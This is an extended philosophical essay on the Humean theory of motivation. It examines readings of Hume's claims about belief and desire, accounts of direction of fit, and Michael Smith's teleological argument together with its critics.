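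If Clara is merely prone to want what she thinks she will enjoy, then she had no relevant desire before she formed her belief, and the belief produced one. Her proneness is a condition for this, not the cause, just as a stone breaks a window only if the glass is brittle, but the stone is the cause. Sandis makes a similar point by citing Plato's *Phaedo*, where Socrates complains of people who confuse a cause with the thing without which it could not be a cause.

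Pigden avoids this result by counting dispositions of this kind as the "pre-existing passion" that every belief needs. But whenever a belief causes a desire, the person must have been disposed to acquire that desire on forming that belief, so on his reading no case could count against Hume. Dispositions also do not fit Hume's description of passions as impressions, which we feel, however faintly.

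A desire for pleasure is different from a disposition to want pleasant things. Someone with the desire would look for enjoyment on a dull afternoon and mind if she found none, while someone with only the disposition might be content until she came across something pleasant, such as a mango. Hume's general appetite sounds more like the desire, but he does not say that it must be active whenever the thought of a pleasure moves us.

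### Radcliffe's defence of the traditional reading

Elizabeth Radcliffe has defended the traditional reading since her article "Why Beliefs Alone Never Motivate" (1999). In *The inertness of reason and Hume's legacy* (2012), she grants that one can read the *Treatise* as letting beliefs about pleasure and pain produce desires by themselves. She argues against this reading from Hume's later works, the *Dissertation on the Passions* and the *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*. There, she argues, Hume traces all motivation to "taste", our capacity to respond to things with feeling, which she takes to be different from belief. On her view, Hume's arguments support the modern theory.

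How much we can learn about the *Treatise* from the later works depends on whether Hume changed his mind in between. Millgram thinks he did, on the closely related question of what distinguishes kinds of mental state. If he is right, the later books may show only what Hume came to think, and the passages about believed pleasures may mean what they seem to mean.

Radcliffe also objects that the newer reading makes Hume disagree with the Humeans, who on her account hold that beliefs do not produce desires. Sinhababu does hold this, but Smith does not. On the newer reading, Hume would still differ from Smith, because Smith thinks the step from belief to desire is rational, while for Hume it would be only a fact about human nature.

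Cohon's encyclopedia entry suggests how Hume could hold both that reason alone cannot motivate action and that a belief about future pleasure can. Such a belief depends on pleasures we have already felt, as well as on reasoning. Clara could not have expected to enjoy the mango if she had never enjoyed anything. Her belief is therefore not a product of reason alone, so it could make her want the mango without contradicting Hume's thesis. This would defend Hume but not the modern theory, which denies that any belief can do this, whatever its source.

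### Does anyone reason about what to do?

Many philosophers use "Humean" for instrumentalism, the view that practical reasoning consists only in working out how to satisfy our desires. Millgram denies that Hume was an instrumentalist. He holds that if reason is the slave of the passions, it cannot give them orders, and he thinks Hume's arguments lead to the conclusion that there is no practical reasoning at all.

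Instrumentalists often point out that Hume says only that reason *alone* cannot move us. They take his point to be that reasoning about means has to start from a desire. Millgram answers that nearly all reasoning has to start from something, so if needing a desire as a premise were enough to show that reason was not acting alone, Hume would have found nothing special about action. Millgram takes him to mean that a passion still has to be added after reasoning has reached its judgement, and that the step from the judgement to the passion is not reasoning.

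On Millgram's reading, Hume's thesis is compatible with beliefs causing desires. Someone who still wants a fruit after learning that it is unripe makes no mistake, and most of us stop wanting it only because of our psychology. Sandis goes further and reads Hume as denying that reasons ever produce our actions: "influencing reasons do not exist, only influencing sentiments". If so, Hume cannot take either side in the modern debate, because both sides assume that what moves us is a reason for which we act.

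Some readers find the sceptical reading too implausible to attribute to Hume. Nicholas Sturgeon finds three models of practical reasoning in the *Treatise*, but he considers the sceptical one "not worth taking seriously" and doubts that Hume took it seriously. Millgram replies that if we interpret philosophers only as saying things we already find plausible, we will learn little from them. The sceptical reading fits the *Treatise* well, since Hume argues there that no passion or action can be contrary to reason. It fits the later *Enquiry* less well, because that argument is missing, and Millgram allows that by then Hume may have come to accept reasoning about means.

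### What Hume can be credited with

Of the three claims, the necessity claim is the safest to attribute to Hume. He treats passions as the immediate causes of intentional action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no place where he allows another state to produce action except by producing a passion, though he never argues for this. On this view, even if Clara's belief made her want the mango, the wanting made her buy it. In *Of liberty and necessity*, Hume lists the will among the immediate effects of pain and pleasure, which might suggest that they can sometimes move us without a desire. But by "the will" he means only the impression we have when we knowingly do something, and he does not seem to regard it as a further cause of action.

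Hume can also accept the separability claim, if "guarantees" means logically guarantees. For him a belief is a lively idea and a desire is an impression, and the existence of one thing never logically requires the existence of another. He could still think that, given human nature, believing something will be pleasant regularly brings a desire for it.

The generation claim, that reasoning cannot produce a new intrinsic desire, cannot be confidently attributed to Hume. He certainly denies that a desire can be the *conclusion* of a piece of reasoning. Whether he also denies that reasoning can *cause* a new intrinsic desire, through a belief about pleasure, depends on whether the person already had a desire for pleasure or was only prone to want what she expected to enjoy. The *Treatise* does not settle this.

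## How does "direction of fit" separate beliefs from desires?

Modern Humeans cannot distinguish desires from beliefs in Hume's way, because few of them accept his view that a passion is an impression that copies nothing. They cannot distinguish them by subject matter either, because a belief and a desire can be about the same thing. Anna can believe that her window is shut and also want it to be shut. Many Humeans instead appeal to direction of fit, an idea that is easy to grasp from examples but hard to define exactly.

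### The shopper and the detective

Most discussions go back to a story in Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man goes round town with a shopping list, while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose "butter" is on both lists but the man has margarine in his basket. The shopper bought the wrong thing, and he can't correct that by changing "butter" to "margarine" on his list. But the detective's mistake is in his record, so he should correct it by making that change.

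The shopper's list and the record of his purchases may agree word for word and both fail to match the basket, yet the mistake lies in a different place for each. Anscombe was comparing a record with an intention or an order, since the shopper's list plays the same role whether he wrote it himself or his wife gave it to him. Later writers took the record to stand for belief and replaced intention with desire. *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises* (Frost 2012) credits John Searle with bringing the phrase "direction of fit" into the philosophy of mind. Searle explained the phrase in terms of where the fault lies. If my belief is false, I can correct the situation by changing the belief, but if my desire is unfulfilled, I can't correct the situation by changing the desire.

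Mark Platts gave the contrast its best-known wording in *Ways of Meaning* (1979), although he had doubts about it himself. He wrote that falsity is "a decisive failing" in a belief, and that we should discard false beliefs. An unfulfilled desire has not failed in this way, and we need not discard it. We should therefore change our beliefs to fit the world, whereas "the world, crudely, should be changed to fit with our desires".

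Platts's qualifier "crudely" leaves unclear what kind of "should" he means. As Frost points out, there is no moral sense in which the world should change to fit someone's desire to commit murder out of curiosity. Law (2007), in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, also finds it natural to say that beliefs ought to fit the world and much less comfortable to say that the world ought to fit desires. If Platts's "should" is moral, his claim about desires is false; otherwise, he needs to explain what it means.

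### Smith's definition

Michael Smith did without "should". Law explains that Smith planned to use the notion of desire in an account of judgements about what people should do, so he would have gone in a circle if he had defined desire by what should happen. In *The Moral Problem*, he looked instead at what beliefs and desires tend to do. Writing p for any statement, he distinguished them as follows:

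- A belief that p tends to go out of existence when its owner has a perception with the content that not-p.
- A desire that p tends to endure when its owner has such a perception, and disposes her to bring it about that p.

A "perception" here is how things appear to someone, whether or not they are that way. Smith calls his definition of direction of fit rough and means it to capture only part of the difference between beliefs and desires. He uses the contrast again to argue that nobody acts without a desire.

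Anna's window shows how the definition works:

1. Anna, in bed with her infection, believes that the window is shut. She also wants it to be shut. Both states have the same p, "the window is shut".
2. She looks up and sees the window standing open. She now has a perception with the content that the window is not shut.
3. Her belief that it is shut disappears.
4. Her desire that it be shut remains, and it disposes her to get up and close it.

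Smith needs the perception in step 2 because, as Sobel and Copp (2001) point out in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, facts do not change our minds until we take them in. If the window had blown open while Anna slept, her belief would not have changed.

### Stubborn beliefs and fickle desires

Sobel and Copp offer several counterexamples to Smith's definition. Fred remains sure that it won't rain even after he sees enormous black clouds approaching and agrees that it looks like rain. Jim is certain that 2 + 2 = 4, and no appearance could shake him. By Smith's definition, Fred and Jim do not believe these things, although they obviously do.

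Some desires fail Smith's test too. Sue supports the 49ers football team, but she changes teams whenever hers starts to lose. Her desire that the 49ers win disappears when she sees them losing, so by the test it is not a desire. Sobel and Copp reject the reply that she really only wants to support whichever team wins, because she can do that only by wanting some particular team to win, at least for a while. In Frost's simpler example, someone wants a car to be red now and gives up the desire on seeing that it isn't. That person may then want the car to be red soon, but that is a different desire.

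Law adds the example of adaptive preferences, which people adjust to what they can get. Amartya Sen reported that Indian women typically rated their own health higher than men rated theirs, although the women were no healthier. He suggested they had grown content because they knew health care was less available to them. Law takes their desire for good care to have disappeared. The survey is weak evidence for this, since a woman can rate her health highly and still want a doctor. But people surely do sometimes stop wanting what they cannot have.

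Smith wrote only that beliefs and desires *tend* to behave in these ways. Law argues that he can't mean that most of them do, because he is trying to say what makes any given state a belief, and the exceptions are beliefs too. He is more likely to mean that every belief has a disposition that something may block. A lump of sugar is soluble even if it doesn't dissolve in water that is already saturated. Perhaps Fred's belief is likewise disposed to give way, but his stubbornness prevents it.

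Law uses a visual illusion to argue against this defence. He draws two parallel lines on a board, measures them to check that they are equal, and adds the arrowheads of the Müller-Lyer illusion, which make one line look longer. He still believes that the lines are equal, and he sees no reason to think that his belief has any tendency to give way. But Smith could answer that the measurement plays the same role as the saturated water. If Law had merely assumed that the lines were equal, he would have changed his mind when they looked unequal.

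This answer handles the illusion, but not Jim's belief about 2 + 2, which no appearance would overturn. In Law's case, his *belief* that the lines only look unequal blocks the disposition. To say when a belief gives way, Smith would therefore have to mention the person's other beliefs in a definition that is supposed to tell us what a belief is.

### The perception clause

Sobel and Copp's main objection is a dilemma. Smith's definition distinguishes mental states by how they respond to a new state, so it has to say what that new state is. If Smith had written that a belief that p tends to go away when the person comes to *believe* that not-p, he would have been explaining belief in terms of belief. "Perceives that not-p" has the same problem, because we don't say that someone perceives that the road is wet unless she believes that it is. Smith therefore chose the odd phrase "a perception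 with the content that not p", which applies even to someone who thinks her eyes are deceiving her.

But a person will not give up a belief because of an appearance she does not trust. On a hot day an experienced driver often sees what look like puddles ahead, and he has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. Smith could require that the person take the appearance as evidence for not-p. But to do that is to believe that the appearance counts in favour of not-p, so the account is circular again.

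Sobel and Copp also consider a broader test, on which a state with the content that p is a belief if any state with the content that not-p tends to drive it out. Desires are supposed to fail this test because a desire that p can survive both the belief that not-p and a conflicting desire that not-p. But a new desire not to visit Paris tends to drive out an intention to visit Paris, so the intention would count as a belief. Settled contentment with never having seen Paris tends to drive out the desire to see it, so that desire would also count as a belief.

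How much the circle matters depends on the purpose of the definition. Lloyd Humberstone denied that Smith was analysing the concept of belief, and if Smith was only pointing out a difference between two states we already recognise, he may mention belief freely. Sobel and Copp think he did intend an analysis. Even then, one could define all the mental states together, by their relations to one another and to what people sense and do, much as one explains "buyer" and "seller" together by describing a sale. Sobel and Copp leave room for such an account, but they expect it to rely on many differences between beliefs and desires, including the inferences they enter into, and not on direction of fit alone.

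### Humberstone's intentions

In a 1992 article called "Direction of Fit", Humberstone located the difference in a further attitude that people have towards their own beliefs and desires. As Frost reports the proposal, anyone who has a belief or a desire also has a standing intention about it:

- Belief: Intend (¬Bp / ¬p). She intends not to believe that p, given that not-p.
- Desire: Intend (p / Wp). She intends that p, given that she wants p.

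The slash means "given that". The condition on belief now mentions only whether p is so, not how things appear. Fred is no longer a problem, because he can sincerely intend not to believe that the day will be dry if it will be wet, and still keep his belief, since he thinks it will be dry. Jim can have the same sort of intention about his arithmetic.

Humberstone's account of desire is less successful, because people have desires that they disown. Someone troubled by a grisly urge to kill does not intend to act on it. Humberstone conceded that "intend" was too strong for such cases but, according to Frost, did not supply a better word.

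Humberstone's account is also circular, as he acknowledged. It uses intentions to explain what it is for a belief to fit the world, but an intention is itself a state that the world is supposed to fit, like the shopper's list. We therefore need to understand one direction of fit before he can explain the other. Another problem is that a dog can believe there is food in its bowl, but it is hard to credit the dog with an intention about its own beliefs.

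Humeans have a particular reason to avoid Humberstone's account. On his view, having a belief requires having an intention about it. If intending something involves wanting it, every belief brings a desire with it, at least the desire not to be wrong. That would contradict the separability claim, which says that no belief guarantees any desire.

### Norms in place of tendencies

Law notices that most of the counterexamples to Smith involve something defective, such as a delusion, an illusion or a preference that hardship has worn down. This suggests defining direction of fit by what *should* happen, as Platts did, but more carefully. Fred's belief does not change in response to the clouds, but perhaps it ought to, and that might be enough to make it a belief.

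Nick Zangwill developed a view of this kind, on which beliefs and desires have "a rational essence". As Sobel and Copp report his 1998 test, a state with the content that p is a belief only if the perceptual experience that p would make the state rational. It is a desire only if the state by itself would make it rational to intend to bring p about. The test allows for stubborn people because it concerns what would be rational for them, not what they do. Zangwill's later *Normativity and the Metaphysics of Mind* explores the metaphysical consequences of such views.

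Illusions still cause difficulty. Law still believes that his two lines are equal, and he *ought* to. An experience makes a belief rational only if the person has no good reason to distrust the experience, and Sobel and Copp conclude that Zangwill faces the same problem as Smith in describing the incoming mental state. Law thinks that adding the necessary qualification leaves only the familiar advice to proportion our beliefs to the evidence.

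Alex Gregory (2012), in *Changing direction on direction of fit*, argues that Humberstone's account faces a problem similar to the usual objection to Smith's. He offers an "unashamedly normative" account that does not mention experience. On his definition, quoted in Paar (2025), *Normative Direction of Fit in Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*, a mental state that P is a desire that P if, supposing that P is not the case, the state gives its owner a subjective reason to make P the case. A subjective reason is, roughly, a reason in light of how she herself sees things. Anna's desire for a shut window gives her such a reason to close it if it is open, but her belief that it is shut does not. Sue's desire for a 49ers victory also counts as a desire, because it need not last through a defeat to give her a reason to cheer while she has it.

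The definition is simpler than Smith's and escapes most of his counterexamples. But it commits anyone who uses it to the claim that all desires give their owners reasons, though the woman with the grisly urge may see nothing in favour of her urge. The Humean theory of motivation is about what explains action, and many who accept it would not want to settle what gives people reasons by defining a word. Smith could not adopt the definition for the further purpose Law describes, because it already contains the notion of a reason, which he hoped to explain.

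Sobel and Copp raise a deeper objection to all normative accounts, which they think get the order of explanation wrong. Murders are wrong because of what distinguishes them from other killings, and likewise, they argue, beliefs should fit the evidence because of what beliefs are. The natural explanation of why Anna's desire gives her a reason to close the window, when her belief does not, is that it is a desire. That explanation can't be right if giving her the reason is what makes it a desire.

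One can reply that rules sometimes do make a thing what it is. A piece of wood is a bishop in chess because of how players may move it. But the rules for bishops apply to that piece because the players have agreed to treat it as one. Something must similarly explain why the norms for belief apply to one of Anna's states and the norms for desire to another. The obvious candidate is a difference in how the two states work, which is how the descriptive accounts distinguish them.

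### Are there two directions at all?

Frost thinks the accounts fail because their underlying idea is confused. Talk of two directions suggests a single relation between mind and world that can run either way. If so, one kind of "ought to fit" should apply to beliefs and, with the order reversed, to desires. Frost finds that moral, evolutionary and rational norms each fail for beliefs or desires, or presuppose the distinction they should explain. That leaves only a bare standard of correctness, on which a false belief is incorrect and so is a world that does not match a desire.

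Even this standard does not apply equally to beliefs and desires. Every belief is true or false, so one can always ask whether it is correct. Anscombe imagined a man who sets out to buy shark tackle in Oxford, where no shop sells it. He never starts to buy any, so no purchase could be the mistaken one. Frost also finds something petulant in blaming the world for not fitting our desires. A man who has put on weight may say that last year's jeans "ought to fit", but the jeans are not at fault.

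In Frost's view, Anscombe never had a theory of this kind. She was contrasting mistakes in what someone thinks with mistakes in what someone does, and only the first kind is a fault in a state of mind. She was also not writing about desires. The shopper makes a mistake because he *intended* to buy butter, whereas someone who fails to act on an unwelcome desire makes no mistake.

This seems right about Anscombe, and it counts against Searle and Platts, who made fault or failing central. It is less of a problem for Smith, who needs only a difference between beliefs and desires, not the symmetry. He wrote in a footnote that talk of direction of fit is often too loose, and recommended speaking directly about patterns of dispositions. Milliken's *In a Fitter Direction* (2008) likewise urges philosophers to abandon the metaphor, arguing that it ignores how complex the roles of belief and desire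 are.

### Could one state have both directions?

Humeans want the distinction for a particular purpose, to show that no belief could do a desire's work. Law sets out the argument:

1. Cognitive states, such as beliefs, have the first direction of fit.
2. Motivational states have the second.
3. No single state could have both.
4. So no cognitive state is a motivational state.

The argument depends on step 3. Smith called the idea of a state with both directions "just plain incoherent", and his definition supports this for a single p, since no state can tend both to disappear and to persist when its owner has a perception that not-p. Frost replies that Smith combines two things in his account of desire, that it persists and that it moves its owner to act, and has not explained why a state could not move its owner to act and yet tend to disappear. For example, a skater's confidence that she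 will land a jump may help her land it, yet vanish as soon as she sees that she is falling. But her confidence helps only because she is already trying to land, so it looks more like a belief with useful effects than a state that is partly desire.

Law argues that on a normative reading one state could have both directions of fit, even towards a single p. Suppose someone offers you a fortune to believe that pixies are marching along the wall, and you manage it. The evidence gives you a reason to drop the belief and the money gives you a different sort of reason to keep it, so there is no contradiction. The example shows that two norms can pull one state in different ways, but not that your belief is also a desire. The money gives you a reason to keep believing that pixies are marching along the wall, whereas a desire that they do so would, on Gregory's definition, give you a reason to make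 that happen.

The more serious challenge is that one state might pass the test for belief with respect to one statement and the test for desire with respect to another. Suppose Anna believes that she ought to rest. This belief may tend to go away if it comes to seem to her that she doesn't need rest. It may also tend to persist when she notices that she is not resting, and dispose her to lie down. It then passes Smith's test for belief with respect to "I ought to rest" and his test for desire with respect to "I am resting". Margaret Little made room for states of this kind, and Gregory went on to argue that all desires are like this. His *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?* defends the view that to desire to do something just is to believe that one has a normative reason to do it. On this view, a single state represents it as true that there is a reason to rest,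 and represents resting as something to be made true. Gregory agrees with Smith that a state with both roles towards the same statement would be a serious problem, but here the roles are towards different statements.

Hunger and thirst are an obvious difficulty for Gregory's view because they seem to be desires but not beliefs about reasons. Gregory cites G. F. Schueler among others who have discussed this difficulty. He replies that the feeling of hunger differs from the desire to eat, and that someone on a religious fast may have the feeling without the desire. But many people who fast would say that they want to eat very much and are holding back. Still, if Gregory is wrong about hunger, it follows only that some desires are not beliefs. Anna's belief that she ought to rest might still be a desire.

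Smith's definition does not assume the Humean theory, and it distinguishes believing that p from wanting p when read as a description of how typical beliefs and desires behave. But the separability claim covers any belief and any desire, including a belief that one ought to rest and a desire to rest. To establish this claim, a Humean must also assume that no state can function as a belief towards one statement and as a desire towards another. The idea of direction of fit does not support this assumption, which is exactly what opponents of the Humean theory deny.

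## Does goal-directed action prove that a desire is always present?

Michael Smith's main argument for the Humean theory starts from what people do and brings in direction of fit only afterwards. When someone acts for a reason, she is trying to achieve something. Anna closes the window to keep out the cold, and she takes her tablets to get well. Smith argues that no one can try to achieve something without a desire. Philosophers call this the teleological argument, after *telos*, the Greek word for an end or goal. Smith published it in 1987 and repeated it in *The Moral Problem*:

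1. To have a motivating reason is, among other things, to have a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world must fit.
3. To be in a state that the world must fit is to have a desire.
4. So to have a motivating reason is, among other things, to have a desire.

The last two steps before the conclusion rely on Smith's definition of direction of fit. On this definition, a desire tends to persist when the desired state appears not to hold, and it disposes the person to bring that state about. Anna's goal of getting well does both while she is ill.

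### Two principles

Smith offered the argument in support of P1, his formula for motivating reasons. According to P1, R is a motivating reason for an agent A to φ at a time t if and only if, for some ψ, R consists at t of A's desire to ψ and her belief that she would ψ if she were to φ, and the desire and the belief are appropriately related. Smith (2004), in *On Humeans, Anti-Humeans, and Motivation*, describes P1 as definitive of the Humean theory.

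In *The Moral Problem* Smith also states a weaker principle, P2, on which A has a motivating reason at t to φ only if, for some ψ, she desires at t to ψ and believes that she would ψ if she were to φ. P2 is only a necessary condition for having a motivating reason, whereas P1 is an account of what the reason consists of.

An anti-Humean can accept P2. Thomas Nagel granted that whenever someone acts with a purpose, we can say that she wants what she is after. But he thought this may follow simply from the fact that she is motivated, in which case the desire need not be what motivated her. Suppose Ben comes to believe that he ought to get treatment and takes his tablets. On Nagel's view, it may be that Ben wanted to take them but was moved by his belief alone.

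Which principle the argument supports depends on how we read its first step. Hardly anyone would deny that a person with a motivating reason has a goal. If the first step means only this, the argument shows that a desire is present whenever someone has a motivating reason, which is all that P2 requires about desire. To reach P1, Smith needs the goal to be part of what the reason consists of. He reads the step this way and calls it "a commonplace", but Nagel denied it, so Smith can't take it for granted against him. The argument therefore supports P2 better than P1. That is still enough for the necessity claim, that no one is motivated to act without a desire.

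None of the steps includes a belief about means, which both principles also require. That half of the requirement is easier to defend, because Anna would not take the tablets to get well unless she thought they would help.

### Having a reason and acting on it

Smith's phrase "appropriately related" matters because a person can have a desire that would explain an action but act for another reason. Anna wanted to get well even on the morning when she swallowed her tablet only to stop her mother nagging. This problem led Donald Davidson to say that a reason must cause the action it explains. He challenged philosophers who denied that reasons are causes to give some other account of the "because" in "she took it because she wanted to get well".

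Being caused by a desire and a belief is not enough to make an action intentional. Davidson himself later described a climber who wants to be rid of the weight and danger of holding another man on a rope, and who realises that he could manage this by letting go. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief cause him to let go, but he does not do so intentionally. Philosophers still disagree about how a desire and a belief must cause an action for it to be intentional.

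The teleological argument does not depend on a solution. In the introduction to *Ethics and the A Priori*, a collection of his essays, Smith (2004) says that motivating reasons "teleologically, and perhaps causally, explain behaviour". His argument is about what sort of state gives a person a goal. On the morning of the nagging, Anna had two goals, to get well and to get some peace. If the argument is sound, each goal involved a desire, so a desire was at work whichever goal moved her. To say which one did, Smith still needs something like Davidson's causal claim.

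### Desires that nobody feels

If a desire were a feeling, Smith's conclusion would look false, because Anna may swallow a tablet on a busy morning without noticing any wish or urge. Mark Platts turned this point into a dilemma for Humeans. When we do something because we think it desirable, Humeans may say that we also felt a desire to do it, but often we can find no such feeling. If they say instead that we had a desire we did not feel, they seem to add nothing to the fact that we did it.

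Smith replies with a dispositional account of desire, on which to desire something is to be in a state that disposes one to act in various ways in various circumstances, given one's other desires and one's beliefs about means. Anna's desire to be well disposes her to take the tablets if she thinks they work and to ring the doctor if they run out. It may also dispose her to feel relief when her fever drops, but she can have the desire without feeling anything.

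Smith gives two main reasons for preferring this account to the view that desires are feelings. One is that people can be wrong about what they want. Smith imagines a man who goes out of his way every day to buy his newspaper at a particular stand. He can't help seeing himself in the mirrors behind the counter, and if the owner took them down he would buy his paper elsewhere. The man would hotly deny that he goes there to look at his reflection, but it is reasonable to think that he does. If desires were like pains, it would be hard to understand how he could be mistaken. The other reason is that a desire, unlike a mere sensation, has an object. Anna desires that she get well, but a headache isn't directed at a state of affairs in this way.

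The mirror example also answers the second half of Platts's dilemma. Attributing to the man an unfelt desire to see his reflection makes a claim about what he would do if the mirrors were gone, and we could test that claim. The charge that the Humean theory is true by definition depends partly on whether Humeans can always give such testable content to the desires they posit.

Smith's account differs greatly from Hume's, which treats even the calmest passion as an impression. It also makes it easier for a state to qualify as a desire, since an intention or a belief about what one ought to do might have the dispositions Smith describes.

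### Does every action have a goal?

Some actions seem to have no goal beyond themselves. Rosalind Hursthouse described a woman who, in a wave of hatred, scratches out the eyes in a photograph of her enemy. She doesn't think this will hurt her enemy, and she isn't doing it to calm herself. Hursthouse concluded that we can act intentionally without a belief and a desire of the usual kind.

Smith answers that when we explain an action in some other way, we usually presuppose that the agent had a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. His own example is explanation by ignorance. Suppose Clara put salt in her tea because she did not know what was in the jar. Her ignorance explains what she did only because we assume she wanted sweet tea and believed the jar held sugar. In the same way, hatred may explain why the woman wants to scratch the photograph. Her goal is then simply to scratch it,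 and she believes that moving her nails across the paper would do that.

Smith (2010), in *Humeanism about Motivation*, describes motivations as pairs of intrinsic desires and means-end beliefs. These pairs have a role in "constitutive" explanations, which explain why a bodily movement is an action at all. When Clara's hand tips the jar, the movement is an action rather than a spasm because her desire for sweet tea and her belief about the jar explain it. Ignorance, hatred and habit help explain why she had that desire and belief, or why they led her to act as she did.

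Smith finds this picture appealing because it unifies many different ways of explaining what people do. That is a good reason to look for a desire behind each action, but it doesn't prove that there always is one. Proctor (2010), in *How moral knowledge motivates*, argues that the Humean theory is not part of our commonsense understanding of action. If so, Smith cannot appeal to common sense to fill the gap. The picture also accommodates Hursthouse's example too easily. If anything a person does intentionally counts as her goal for that reason alone, we learn little about why she acted from the fact that she had a goal.

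Jonathan Dancy's view that people's reasons are the considerations they have in view also bears on the first step. If Anna's reason for taking tonight's dose is that the infection might come back, that reason cannot consist even partly of having a goal, because having a goal is a state of mind. This is an objection to P1 but does not affect P2. Dancy himself treats a desire as the state of being motivated, not as what motivates, so he can agree that a desire is present whenever someone acts.

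Dancy's view has difficulty with actions based on false beliefs. If Anna's infection is viral, she takes the tablet because, as she supposes, it will stop the infection coming back, but it won't. Her believing this can explain why she took the tablet, but what she believes is false, and it is odd to explain an event by something that is not the case. Dancy accepts the oddity and holds that the agent's reason can explain an action without being true. One compromise is that her reason is a fact when her belief is true and a state of mind when it is false. But then two patients who think and act exactly alike could have different kinds of reason merely because one of them has a virus. Cases of error support Smith's view that states of mind are part of the explanation, although they show only that a *belief* must be. Dancy says that if states of mind do explain actions, they should be beliefs,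 not belief-desire pairs.

### Could an intention or a belief set the goal?

The third step, that any state the world must fit is a desire, has attracted the most criticism. Intentions are an obvious counterexample, since Anna's decision last week to finish her tablets can set her a goal today whether or not she still wants to finish them. Michael Bratman argued that intentions and desires play different roles. A person can want to spend Saturday at the sea and also want to spend it in the mountains without confusion, but she can't sensibly intend both. Once she has settled on the sea, she stops weighing the options and starts looking up trains.

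A Humean can reply that Anna's intention is a desire in Smith's sense, because it persists while the course is unfinished and disposes her to finish it. This saves the third step by counting intentions as a kind of desire. But "desire" then covers much more than ordinary wanting, and the important question becomes whether a belief can produce an intention by itself. Alternatively, the Humean can say that no one forms an intention unless she already wants something it would serve. That may be true, but Smith's argument does not show it, because it concerns the state of having a goal, not how a person comes to be in that state.

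Smith's example of a cat shows that goals do not always depend on beliefs about what is good. The cat meows at the door in the morning because she is hungry and wants food, and she isn't sophisticated enough to have views about what justifies meowing. But people do have views about what justifies their actions, and the example does not settle whether a person's belief that something is good could also give her a goal without a further mental state.

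Smith's main reply is that a single state with both directions of fit would be incoherent. Bromwich (2009) answers in *Clearing conceptual space for cognitivist motivational internalism*, much as Margaret Little does, that a single state can have each direction of fit towards a different thing. The belief that adultery is wrong, for example, may also dispose someone to be faithful.

Smith also replies that such a state, even if coherent, is implausible. If one state were both the judgement and the motivation, no one could lose the motivation and keep the judgement. Smith thinks that people with depression do this, and calls it a fact of ordinary moral experience. Bromwich answers that ordinary experience shows only that they *say* they still hold the judgement. She cites studies in which depressed people think irrationally and view themselves, their surroundings and their future too negatively.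 These findings make Smith's confidence look premature, but they don't establish that depressed people lose the judgement. A woman who wrongly thinks she is worthless may still believe, and fully understand, that she ought to visit her sick father.

Bromwich also argues that all beliefs, not just moral ones, can move people to act without an independent desire. She imagines Margot, a researcher who supposedly believes that flatback turtles are endangered. When a colleague asks Margot whether she knew this, she shakes her head, though she has no wish to deceive anyone. She later says that she didn't realise any marine turtles were dying out, and she doesn't expect an article on flatbacks to mention the danger. We would find it hard to accept that Margot has the belief. Bromwich infers that to believe something is, in part, to be disposed to act, think, feel and expect as if it were true.

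This is plausible as an account of belief, but it does not show that a belief can give anyone a goal. Bromwich has to stipulate that Margot does not want to be dishonest, because if Margot wanted to mislead her colleague, she would shake her head while believing that the turtles are endangered. So what the belief disposes her to do seems to depend on what she wants. Gibbons similarly argues that whether it is reasonable to take an umbrella because one believes it is raining depends on one's other states of mind, such as whether one wants to stay dry. He thinks the belief "I ought to do this" is a much better candidate for a belief that can make an action reasonable on its own.

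In his 2010 restatement, Smith acknowledges a deeper objection to his theory, that Hume was wrong to think of desires and beliefs as distinct existences. He complains that one version of the final objection he considers leaves unclear what it is for something to *seem good* to someone. The complaint is fair. Suppose it seems good to Anna to rest. If this seeming already includes some inclination to rest, then the state that moves her is partly a desire, and a Humean can accept the example. If it doesn't, we still need an explanation of how it moves her.

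### One idea of fit or several?

Mary Clayton Coleman thinks the critics of the third step have overlooked a more basic weakness. Smith uses the idea of direction of fit at several stages of his defence, and she argues that no single conception of it can support them all. We can see the difficulty by applying the normative and dispositional conceptions to his steps in turn.

Suppose "must fit" means that if a state and the world do not match, one of them is at fault. The second step then sounds right. If Anna means to shut the window and shuts the cupboard instead, the mistake is in what she did and not in her goal. But the third step becomes doubtful, because many desires are not states that the world must fit in this sense. If I want it to rain and it doesn't, nothing is at fault, as Gibbons points out. Intentions meet this standard best.

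If Smith means "must fit" in the dispositional sense of his own definition, the second step is still plausible, since having a goal at least involves being disposed to pursue it. The third step is also plausible if we call every state with this disposition a desire, but then a belief could be a desire too. Ben's belief that he ought to get treatment would count as a desire if it persisted while he was untreated and disposed him to take the tablets. He would then have acted on a desire, as Smith's conclusion requires, and anti-Humeans could accept this.

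Smith can block this result only by adding that no belief has such a disposition. Gibbons observes that this addition restates the Humean theory, and so cannot be part of an argument for it. Gibbons also raises a less serious objection. If I hope that my team won last night and hear on the radio that it lost, my hope does not persist and dispose me to change the result. A hope about the past is therefore not a desire by Smith's definition, though in a broad sense it surely is one. But Smith's argument requires a desire only where there is a goal, and nobody can have a past victory as a goal.

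Smith intends the dispositional reading. On that reading, the argument supports the necessity claim well, as long as "desire" covers every state that disposes a person to pursue something. It does not establish the separability claim, that no belief guarantees any desire.

### Where the desire comes from

Philip Pettit replied to Smith the same year in *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987). He complained that Smith had neither identified the central issue between Humeans and their opponents nor given arguments that would settle it in the Humeans' favor. In his answer, Smith distinguishes two objections. The first is that the desires that move people may themselves be beliefs about value. Smith thinks this differs only in name from the proposal that a single state is both belief-like and desire-like, which he had already rejected. The second is that even if desires are distinct from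 beliefs, beliefs might cause them and make it rational to have them, and Smith had not discussed whether they do.

Smith calls this question crucial but separate from the question of what a motivating state is. He seems right that they are separate. The four steps of his argument describe the state someone is in when she has a goal, not how that state arose, so they cannot support the generation claim that reasoning from beliefs alone never produces a new intrinsic desire. Pettit also has a point, though, because many anti-Humeans care about how the state arose. If Ben's belief that he ought to get treatment can rationally produce a desire for it, then his reason can set him a new goal, and it matters much less that a desire comes between the belief and the action.

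Gibbons discusses an example of Nagel's that shows how little the teleological argument settles here. You don't want any milk today, but you believe that you will want some tomorrow, so you go to the shop. Smith says that your belief concerns a normative reason, not a motivating one. Gibbons objects that Smith must then say either that your trip makes no sense, which is false, or that it is not intentional because no desire caused it, which makes the Humean theory true by definition. Smith could give a better answer, which is that you went because you had come to want milk in the house tomorrow, and your belief about tomorrow may have produced that desire. This answer keeps the necessity claim but gives up the generation claim.

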